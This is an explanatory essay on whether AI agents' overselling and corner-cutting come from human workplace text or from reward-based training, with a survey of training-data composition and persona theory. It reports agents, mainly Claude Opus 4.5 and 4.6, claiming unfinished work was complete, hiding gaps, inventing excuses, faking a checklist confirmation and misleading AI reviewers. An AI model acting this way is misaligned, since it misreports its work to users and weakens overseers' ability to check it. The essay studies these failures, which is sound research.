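# Whether AI Models Learn Overconfidence and Corner-Cutting from Human Workplace Text

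## The habits observed and the explanations offered for them

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as rewriting a program or working through a folder of documents, with little supervision. People who give agents long or difficult jobs keep reporting the same habits. Like an employee who takes more care over the status report than over the work, the agent declares the work finished when parts are missing, plays down problems it ran into, or states guesses as facts.

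One explanation for the resemblance is the imitation account, according to which models oversell and cut corners because the people who wrote their training text did so. Companies train language models on huge collections of human writing, including workplace text, which is anything people write in the course of a job, such as code, code reviews, tickets, emails, plans, status reports and company filings. The main rival is the reward account, according to which the habits come from a later stage of training, when models practise tasks and earn good scores for work that merely looks finished. If the text is at fault, developers should filter or rebalance it, but doing so will help little if the scoring is at fault.

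### Reports from users and developers

In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a long description of the habits by its researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He writes that Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left large, loosely specified tasks incomplete and then claimed to have finished them. Its closing message typically listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and either omitted the gaps or mentioned them where a reader would miss them. The missing parts tended to be the tricky ones, where a quick look would not show whether the model had done them. For one small research project, he asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A") and try some variations, and he told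 it to be thorough. It skipped substantial parts without saying so.

One episode shows several of the habits together. Greenblatt wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase from mostly ordinary Python to asynchronous code, which lets a program pause one operation and work on another. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that included making the changes and testing them. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed, but only because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

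When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model did not mention the gap. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this and again did not mention what was left, and he had to prompt it several more times to check its work.

Programmers use "additive approach" to describe a respectable practice, and the model surely learned the phrase from them. The phrase is little evidence, though, that the model also learned the habit of making excuses from programmers. A model gets all of its vocabulary from human text, so it would word an excuse in programmers' terms whether it learned that habit from them or from the way developers scored its work.

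In Greenblatt's examples, agents repeatedly answered honestly when asked directly about problems, but he "virtually never" saw one volunteer that it might have done a poor job. An agent that was setting up new machines ran a script, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done. When he found the machines misconfigured and asked about it, the agent readily described the failure. Another agent wrote a set of test questions that each gave away one of the intermediate steps the answerer was supposed to work out. It presented a neatly formatted sample when asked to show some of the data, and pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

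He wrote strongly worded instructions against stopping early, but the model often did not follow them. He then added an exit checklist and a mechanism that kept the session open until the model output a sentence promising that it had completed the list. The model sometimes output the sentence without completing the list. When a second AI system reviewed the work and found parts missing, the model produced excuses, such as time limits that did not exist. Layers of checks eventually contained most of the problem, though they made the work slower and more bloated. The reviewing systems helped only partly, because a persuasive write-up could lead them to accept results the agent had not achieved.

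These observations all come from one person, whose use of the models is unusual. Greenblatt runs agents unsupervised for long stretches, often on tasks that are very hard or whose results are difficult to check. He expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming that a person follows closely. For many of his examples, he cannot say how much the model lacked the right aims and how much it lacked ability. His comparison of the two models is also rough. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its larger working memory (a million tokens, or word fragments, against 200,000). It also cheated more, but by then he had begun giving it tasks that made cheating easier.

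Other users have reported similar behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and repair. The agent reported on all 80 but had opened only 11. The habits are not limited to one company, as OpenAI has acknowledged that its own coding agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist. The same article reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April 2026 and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic traced the change to a range of programming issues, one of them an attempt to make the model more concise. An observer could easily have attributed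 the effects of these recent product changes to habits learned from people.

The evidence on models newer than Opus 4.6 is mixed. Much of it comes from system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. In June 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, highlights a test of how honestly the model summarises its own coding work, in which 4.6% of the summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a very large improvement in roughly the habit that Greenblatt complained of. But the card also covers 886 sessions of real use inside Anthropic, and *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) says the company described six recurring kinds of failure in them. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort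 and presented guesses as facts. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties", which does not rule out that earlier ones remained.

A model can score well on tests and still behave badly in use. Greenblatt had argued in April that the problems concentrate on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. That limit rises with each model, so a fixed set of tests gets easier while people hand over harder work. He nonetheless gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour would be greatly reduced on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6.

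### Training stages and graders

Explanations of the habits differ mainly over which stage of training produced them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain why this simple task teaches a model so much. A model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some grasp of ambition and concealment to continue a story in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue documents by any author and has no settled character of its own.

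Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. In one part, the model does more imitation, this time of example answers the developers selected. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. This happens whether or not the developers wanted that behavior, so a great deal depends on the grader, which is whatever assigns the score.

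A grader may be a person who reads two answers and picks the better one. People are good at recognising what they like, but a wrong answer can still please or impress them. For code and mathematics, developers prefer automatic tests, which run the program or compare the result with a known answer. These tests take few resources to run and are not affected by flattery, but they miss anything their designers did not think to test. A grader can also be another language model that works from written criteria. It can judge essays, research reports and software design, where no automatic test exists, but a misleading summary can fool it, as happened with the AI reviewers in Greenblatt's projects.

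Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The risk is greatest on hard-to-check tasks, where the grader cannot reliably tell good work from work that looks good. Most office work is hard to check. It may take months to find out whether a market analysis was careful or whether a refactored program is easy to maintain.

### The imitation account

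Set out as an argument, the imitation account has four premises:

1. Workplace text records these habits, often enough for a model to pick them up.
2. In learning to predict such text, a model learns the habits along with the vocabulary and the format.
3. An agent that receives a job falls into the role of the kind of person who wrote the text.
4. Post-training does not remove the habits.

The argument needs all four premises. Even Premise 1, which looks the safest, has a problem, because a status report records what its writer claimed but seldom whether the claim was true. A model could learn a confident tone from the reports alone. To learn the fuller pattern of skipping the testing and then reporting it as done, it would also need documents that show how the report differed from the work, such as a bug ticket filed three weeks later or a frank message to a colleague.

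Premise 3 has the most developed theory behind it. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas (the kinds of author or character whose behaviour it reproduces at a given moment), and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite cases in which the Assistant spoke as if it were a human worker. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would train a model to claim it was wearing a blazer, so that claim very likely came from human text, but this doesn't show that the habit of skipping tests did too.

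Assigning a model a role can change how it behaves as well as how it describes itself. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which researchers cast language models as managers and employees, or principals and teachers, and let them talk. The models in junior roles conceded arguments more readily and more often complied when a superior asked for something unsafe. The researchers assigned these roles explicitly, but the imitation account makes a stronger claim, that an agent takes on the role of a corner-cutting employee when the prompt describes only a job. If the habits belonged to a role, a prompt describing a thorough and candid worker should displace them, but Greenblatt's instructions often failed to do so.

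Premise 4 also needs a supporting reason, because developers use post-training to change how a base model behaves. The most obvious reason is that graders cannot see the habit on hard-to-check tasks and so never penalise it. But a grader that cannot see corner-cutting may well reward it, and the imitation account would then partly depend on the rival explanation that training rewards the habit.

The first popular version of the idea that AI models learn corner-cutting from human text appeared in late 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year (Science Times, 2023). A developer, Rob Lynch, tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a December date and with a May date in its instructions.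 Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that the December answers were 5% shorter, a statistically significant difference by Lynch's test. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the test assumed normally distributed answer lengths, which these were not. He ran a test suited to the data and found no difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* His result removes the evidence for a seasonal effect but doesn't refute the general idea that models learn such habits from human text. The episode also shows how readily people accept a human explanation for a model's lapses.

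A computational physicist made a broader claim in a 2025 essay on deceitful, sycophantic and lazy AI. The physicist observes that workplaces are full of people pretending to be busy, and suggests that models trained to imitate people may imitate this too. Most of the essay, however, is about incentives. Its main analogy is a researcher who breeds mice to solve mazes but can measure only how fast the cheese disappears. Mice that squeeze through weak points in the walls beat mice that learn the route, and after enough generations only the cheats are left. The physicist adds that companies also want models that use little computing power, which favours seeming to succeed with the least computation. The essay's strongest argument therefore supports the explanation based on rewards, since the mice come to cheat through selection and not by copying anyone.

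More recent research, described in Fortune (2026), concerns "trendslop", the tendency of models to recommend whatever is fashionable in business. The researchers attribute it to the favourable or unfavourable associations that words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization" carry in the training text. This research covers the advice models give, not how diligently they work. *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, a 2026 paper, examines the conduct of groups of AI agents in simulated workplaces. Its agents formed coalitions, took credit for others' work and issued ultimatums without any instruction to be coercive, and a further study in the paper looked at free-riding. The paper attributes such behaviour to training data in which it is statistically normal. But its three studies observe finished models under different prompts, and none of them changes the training text, so the attribution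 remains an interpretation. The paper is still the closest published match to the idea that models learn overconfidence and corner-cutting from workplace text. Many people find that hypothesis natural, but nobody has properly defended it, and no named author appears to have argued from what status reports, tickets and plans contain and how often they mislead.

### Rival explanations

On the reward account, reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks would produce these habits even if every author in the training text had been scrupulous. If a grader gives the same score to finished work and to work that only looks finished, and the latter takes less effort, training will favour work that only looks finished. Greenblatt himself suspects this cause, and he calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, gave Nolan the example of human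 graders who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. In the weaker form of the account, a model has picked up habits that happened to score well and carries them into settings with no grader. In the stronger form, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to its estimate of what the grader rewards. Pretraining remains relevant in both forms, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces now and then, and human text may have supplied the first instances.

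The reward account explains why models would have these habits, but not why the habits look so much like people's. The convergence account explains the resemblance. Employees and models both answer to judges who see the report more clearly than the work, so they develop similar behaviour without either copying the other. An undated blog post, *Agents have a human personality problem*, combines this with imitation. It describes a team of AI agents in which the engineers ignored the domain experts, and blames this partly on the human language the agents had learned from and partly on collaboration itself, which causes the same problems whoever takes part. There is some evidence that people and models give way to the same pressure. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, experienced human recruiters did the same task as 18 models. The recruiters' violation rate was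 1.20% when they had only a description of the job, and 11.63% when they also had a company policy memo that pushed against compliance. The models' rates rose more steeply, and nine of the 18 ended up above the human figure. Convergence predicts this result, but so does imitation, because a model that had learned how recruiters behave from their writing would also give way to the memo. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models that had read little workplace text but had faced the same incentives.

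Some of the behaviour may come from limited ability rather than habit. A model that loses track of a long task will leave parts out, and one that cannot judge its own work will sound confident about bad work. To an observer, both look like concealment. The improvement that Greenblatt saw with a larger working memory fits this explanation, and so does his impression that agents sometimes relax the terms of a hard problem because they have not understood them. The agents' ready confessions fit it less well, because an agent that can say at once that its script failed had that information when it reported success. However, a direct question may prompt a check that the model would not otherwise have run, in which case the model failed to check its work rather than hid what it knew. This is plausible for the flawed test questions, which the agent may not have examined until Greenblatt asked about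 them. It is much less plausible for the machine set-up, where the model had already received the error messages.

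## What workplace writing is in the training data

The imitation account assumes that training data includes a good deal of workplace text, and that this text shows people overselling their work and skipping the hard parts. Both assumptions are hard to check, because most workplace writing never leaves the company and the leading AI developers do not publish the make-up of their training data. The strongest evidence comes from a few collections that their makers released in full.

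### Open collections

The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, was a standard training dataset for some years. It combined 22 sources. By EleutherAI's figures, code from GitHub, where programmers share software, made up 7.6% of the dataset, US court opinions 6.1%, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 5.1%, the background sections of US patents 3.7%, and emails from the energy company Enron 0.14%. On a generous count, almost 23% of the Pile was workplace text, but nearly all of that was finished work meant for outsiders. Of these sources, only the Enron emails show colleagues writing to each other inside a company, and they are public because a federal regulator released them while investigating Enron.

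Later collections are much larger and rely more on general web pages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first collection, in which 83.5% of the text came from web pages and 13.8% was code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the data for the second generation of models, over 95% of which came from the web. The developers also dropped code from GitHub repositories with fewer than two stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). The pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code. Most of the remainder is mathematics.

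| Collection | General web pages | Code | Other work-related sources listed separately (academic papers aside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 28.1% | 7.6% | Court opinions 6.1%, Stack Exchange 5.1%, patents 3.7%, Enron emails 0.14% |
| *Dolma* | 83.5% | 13.8% | None |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 95% | 2.1% | None |
| *Olmo 3* | 76.1% | 6.9% | None |

The comparison is rough because the Pile's shares are measured in bytes, while those of at least the two later mixes are measured in tokens. A collection marked "None" may still contain other workplace text, since web pages include press releases, company blogs, public bug trackers and outage reports. Nobody knows how much. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics but not by type of document, so a progress report on a software project and a tutorial on the same software would be in the same group.

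Developers also filter the internal documents that do reach the web. The Olmo 3 developers used language models to find personal information in the academic PDFs and to classify each document by type. They kept documents containing personal information only if that type is meant for the public. For example, they would keep a conference paper that names its authors and their employers, but remove a bank statement with the same details. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

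The developers' data selection favoured text that teaches over routine office prose. For web pages, they trained a quality classifier to prefer text resembling simple explanations and conversations with AI assistants, then repeated high-scoring pages and discarded many low-scoring ones. A weekly progress report would probably score low. The code came from a set that its makers had filtered for educational value, but even well-chosen public code contains bugs that a model can copy.

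Some of the training data is synthetic, meaning that language models wrote or rewrote it. After the main pretraining run, the Olmo 3 developers trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it synthetic. This material included reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and other finished models. If those models already oversold their work, a new model could pick up the habit from their text without learning it from human employees. The older models might have acquired it through reinforcement learning, so finding the habit in a base model would not prove that it came from people.

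It is not known how closely this resembles the training data for Claude or GPT. The Allen Institute's *OLMo* (2024) reports that developers often withhold the pretraining data even for models they otherwise release, let alone for closed ones. A company that can afford to license private documents could have a very different mix.

### Company filings

US companies that sell shares to the public must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in a database called EDGAR. These filings are a large body of workplace text, but they are mostly missing from the web collections. Wang and Levy, in *BeanCounter*, gathered all of the filings and their attachments into a dataset of 159 billion tokens, or about 111 billion without duplicates. They found less than 0.1% of it in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve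 AI* puts Common Crawl, the web archive behind most such collections, at under 15 trillion tokens without duplicates. The filings, also without duplicates, are about a hundredth of that size.

The filings are much milder in tone than web text. Wang and Levy compared sentences that mention nationality, religion, sex and similar traits, because offensive language tends to cluster there. For the most common terms, sentences in the filings scored at least 59% lower on toxicity than those in C4. The researchers then continued pretraining two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, on a billion tokens of filings. On prompts designed to draw out offensive text, Pythia's toxicity score fell by about a third and Phi's by 18%. Both models improved slightly on two finance tests, but Phi got worse at some general tasks.

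A fairly small amount of business prose can thus change how a model writes, which is part of what the imitation account requires. But toxicity has little to do with candour, and Wang and Levy did not test whether the models became more likely to oversell. They do warn that a model trained on company filings might learn to deceive users in ways that are hard to detect, because companies want to project a certain image and a filing can obey the regulations "while being subtly misleading". They put filings from companies that the SEC had caught in fraud, about 300 million tokens, into a separate part of the dataset, which other researchers could use to test for this.

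Filings also don't represent everyday office writing well. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify them, false statements can bring civil and criminal penalties, and lawyers fill them with warnings about what might go wrong. A model that imitated annual reports closely might well hedge more than it should.

### The trade in company archives

AI companies have recently begun to buy internal documents that aren't on the web. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* (2026) describes how cielo24, a transcription company that was closing, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the task tracker Jira for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The sale went through SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, which handled nearly 100 such sales in the year to April 2026. TechSpot reports payouts of $10,000 to $100,000 per company, a range cielo24 must have exceeded.

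By October the firm's new marketplace had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his code and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for his company's documents and messages from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

Other buyers have offered more. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that Mercor, a data supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the startup Warmly, whose founder refused. Protege, another data company, had handled at least $100 million in deals by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports that brokers' emails reviewed by WIRED mentioned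 one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, but those were sales pitches, not completed deals.

The largest known sale of workplace data came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the airline's internal data at a bankruptcy auction for $10 million. Early reports put the archive at 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. A November court filing raised this to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). A judge approved the sale on 17 November. Google will use the data to improve its language models and other products, according to a court notice cited in Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*.

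These sales come too late to explain most of the behaviour in question. Greenblatt described his trouble with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in April 2026, when Spirit was still flying. Users were calling ChatGPT lazy in 2023, about two years before demand for such archives took off. Labs may have bought private documents earlier without anyone reporting it, but judging by the known dates, any imitation would have to come mainly from public text.

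The amounts are also small by pretraining standards. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* advertises more than 3 billion tokens analysed from about 100 companies, which is roughly 0.05% of the Olmo 3 mix. Spirit's archive could matter more. If its 1.9 billion emails averaged 100 tokens each, they would total 190 billion tokens, or about 3% of that mix, though much less would remain after removing quoted replies and automatic notices.

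Much of the material reportedly goes into reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. TechSpot says developers use it to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise office tasks, and that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on them. Surge AI buys archives for this purpose. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, a longer extract from the Forbes article, says micro1 sells labs a mock holding company where agents can practise financial work and manage calendars.

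In a gym, the agent works in an environment built from old emails and tickets. It might have to find the right file, decide which of two contradictory messages is current and finish the job, and a grader then scores the result. The agent isn't trained to predict what the employees wrote, so it need not copy any carelessness in their work. Its habits will depend on what the grader can detect. The agent could still learn to imitate the employees if a developer used their solution as the model answer, because it would then score well for resembling them. There is little public evidence either way, and no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

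The archives contain linked records of the same problem, which public text mostly lacks. 财联社 gives the example of a ticket that says an employee cannot log in to a website, followed by a Slack discussion of the cause, an email with the solution and a related code change on GitHub. Anyone who reads all four can judge whether the email was accurate. A model trained to predict such records could learn to skip a test and then report success, but it could also learn what happens when the problem returns and someone reopens the ticket.

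However, sellers may remove some of the most revealing documents. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude safety and disciplinary records, medical files, and drug tests. An airline's safety and disciplinary records are likely to describe people cutting corners. The data is also biased toward failed companies, which make up many of the sellers. Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for an AI that is supposed to succeed in business.

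### What the writing shows of the work

Even a complete archive would be biased, because people write many workplace documents for someone who will judge them. In a 2007 study, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers about their status reports. The managers wrote biased reports about 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. The study didn't audit the reports themselves, but managers have little reason to exaggerate how often they bias them.

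Overconfidence at work is also common when nobody is trying to impress a superior. Over about ten years, the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked finance executives for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. People's own work is easier to judge than the stock market, but they are often too optimistic about that too, for example when estimating how long a job will take (the planning fallacy).

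There is good reason to think that overconfidence and corner-cutting are widespread among people who write workplace text. It is much less clear that a model could detect these habits in the text, since a status report seldom shows whether its claims were true. The open collections also contain few internal status reports.

Skipped work leaves even less of a record, since an engineer who decides not to run a check seldom writes a memo about it. Researchers have measured a similar gap in science, where people abandon whole studies without publishing anything. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments that had all gone through the same US programme, so they knew about the unpublished ones too. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results. Since academic PDFs are 13.6% of the Olmo 3 mix, this kind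 of selection very probably affects what models are trained on. A model could learn from honest papers that ideas work out more often than they do. That would be a form of learning overconfidence from workplace text, even if the people who wrote the papers were not overconfident.

People do put some corner-cutting in writing, often without recognising it as such. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next flight against what they had last accepted instead of the original standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people in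 an organisation become so used to departing from a standard that they no longer notice they are doing it.

This did not require anyone to lie. The reviews were careful technical writing that concluded the risk was acceptable, with no sign that anything was wrong. A model trained on them might learn how to justify a lowered standard without learning that the standard had been lowered. Vaughan's work is a case study and does not estimate how common this process is, but people in healthcare, aviation and software engineering have since recognised it in their own fields.

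When a workplace failure becomes public, the published accounts usually judge it. A presidential commission published a long report on Challenger, and software companies post reviews of their outages. Auditors and courts set out what someone claimed and what was true, and textbooks tell programmers to test their work and report problems early. Such texts often describe overconfidence and corner-cutting more fully than a status report could, and they mostly condemn both. They are also easier to find in the open collections. The Pile gave court opinions more than 40 times the weight of the Enron emails, and the Olmo 3 filters favour explanatory text.

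A model trained on public text has probably read more criticism of corner-cutting than first-hand examples it could recognise as such. This weakens the premise that workplace text shows these habits often enough to teach them, unless a model can learn a habit from text that condemns it. Nobody appears to have counted the two kinds of text in any training dataset.

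## How learning to predict text can become acting like its authors

How pretraining uses a document determines whether a model can pick up a habit from workplace text, or even from text that condemns the habit. The training objective is simple.

### The next-token loss

In pretraining, a model reads a document one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at each step is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that gave that token a 50% chance loses 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 1% loses 4.61. For a document with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the total is:

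L = −Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to n

Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this total over the whole collection. To see where the lowest point lies, write p for the frequencies with which tokens really follow a given context in the training text. The average loss in that context has two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text inherently is, and training doesn't change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, including any that come from the authors' bad habits.

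Suppose "The migration is" comes before "complete" in 80% of reports and before "unfinished" in the other 20%, although only half of the migrations were complete. A model that gives "complete" an 80% chance has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives it a 50% chance, matching the facts, has a loss of 0.69. Training pushes the model towards the writers' optimism here because the loss depends on the reports, not on the migrations.

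The pseudonymous researcher janus likewise argues in *Simulators* (2022) that training optimises GPT-style models to be realistic rather than correct, so they predict people faithfully even where people are likely to be wrong. A clever model can still predict foolish behaviour. If so, making models larger would not by itself remove overselling, and might make them imitate it more accurately.

Real models only approach the minimum, and they rarely meet the same long context twice, so they have to generalise from similar ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of its training text. This smoothing matters for agents. When Greenblatt's agent reported success after its script had failed, the error messages were in its context. In public text, error messages are probably followed by a request for help or a diagnosis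 much more often than by a claim that the job is done, so close imitation would have led the agent to discuss the error.

Imitation explains what the agent did only if the model learned how reports sound from reports with no record of the work attached, and then wrote the same way when the record was available to it. That could happen, but the training loss does not imply that it would.

### Text as a mixture of authors

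The frequencies in a training collection pool the habits of many different writers. One way to write this is as a mixture:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z), summed over z

Here z is a kind of author, p(z) is that kind's share of the documents, and p(x | z) is the probability that such an author would write document x. Nobody labels the documents with z. But the opening of a document gives clues to its author, and a model that uses them will predict the rest better. After a context c, Bayes' rule gives the new weight on each kind of author:

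p(z | c) = p(z) p(c | z) / p(c)

Suppose that 30% of status reports come from authors who oversell and 70% from candid authors. The phrase "all tests pass" appears in 60% of the oversellers' reports and 20% of the candid authors' reports. Out of 100 reports, 18 from oversellers and 14 from candid authors contain the phrase. Once the phrase appears, the chance that the author is an overseller rises from 30% to 56% (18 out of 32).

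The new weights also affect predictions of sentences that have nothing to do with tests. If oversellers mention a known problem in 10% of their reports and candid authors in 70%, the chance that a report mentions one is 52% at the outset and 36% after "all tests pass", assuming that mentioning a problem and writing "all tests pass" are independent for each kind of author. A frank sentence shifts the weights toward candid authors. If "I have not tested the rollback" is ten times as common among candid authors, adding it lowers the chance that the author is an overseller from 56% to 11%.

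Out of a hundred reports, a base model that had learned this mixture would write about 30 like an overseller and 70 like a candid author, rather than inflating all of them slightly. The model's own words become part of the context as it generates text, so the phrases it happened to produce early in a report would tend to determine which kind of author it imitated. A user's question is also part of the context. People who leave a fault out of a report will often admit it when asked, so the ready confessions that Greenblatt got from his agents are roughly what a mixture of human authors would produce, though other explanations also predict them.

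Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote as that kind of author 89% of the time.

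Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether the star rating was favourable, though the network had never seen the ratings. Setting the unit's value high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

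In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, had learned to represent a truthful kind of author. They trained the model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated questions of the same type. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

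The test itself may partly explain the improvement, because many of its questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered that share to 31%, so in this experiment untruthfulness carried over to new material more reliably than truthfulness.

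Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny models on arithmetic by invented authors, using made-up operations that each had a right and a wrong meaning. When some authors were right about nearly everything and others wrong about nearly everything, the models could generalize an author's reliability to operations they had not seen that author use. They could not do this dependably when each author was right about different operations. It seems that a model can learn a general kind of author only if the relevant traits occur together in the text.

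Overselling may not go together with much other behavior. The survey by Snow, Keil and Wallace suggests that many project managers are candid in one report and not in the next. If so, z might have to stand for a situation, such as a late project with an impatient client, more than for a type of person. On this version of the imitation account, the same model would oversell in some jobs and not in others, depending on how closely each job resembled the situations in which people oversell.

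### From observation to behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. People, by contrast, imitate when they want to. Byrnes gives the example of skateboarding, which becomes more attractive when someone you admire takes it up and less attractive when someone you despise does. Similarly, a person can read a hundred inflated status reports and resolve never to write one. A base model doesn't choose what to imitate, so an inflated report by a widely despised writer trains it as effectively as any other.

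Byrnes attributes nearly all of a current model's competence to this kind of imitation. He guesses that a model asked for a difficult proof might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of answering correctly before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. On those figures, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by 300 by favouring some of the patterns already in the model over others.

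This way of counting is less helpful for explaining why a habit is common. Suppose a base model falsely claims to have finished 1% of its tasks, and the fully trained agent does so for 40%. Pretraining would get nearly all the credit, because an untrained model produces random characters and never claims anything. But a developer who wants fewer false claims needs to know what raised the rate from 1% to 40%. Someone who accepts everything Byrnes says about imitation can still attribute these habits to reward. Byrnes himself cautions that models do not always generalise as people do, that much of their training text is fiction or raw data, and that his rule of thumb may fail if reinforcement learning grows enough. He has since identified AI graders as the source of the habits that Greenblatt described.

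### Selecting the Assistant

Post-training also changes which author a model sounds like. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects among the personas learned in pretraining. Their theory predicts that each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. The most literal version of the theory, which they consider somewhat too strong, uses the same calculation as the "all tests pass" example, with training examples in place of the phrase.

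The theory explains some odd results. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began answering as though they lived in the 19th century, and said the US had 38 states. Models trained to slip security holes into code became malicious in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this contrast to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

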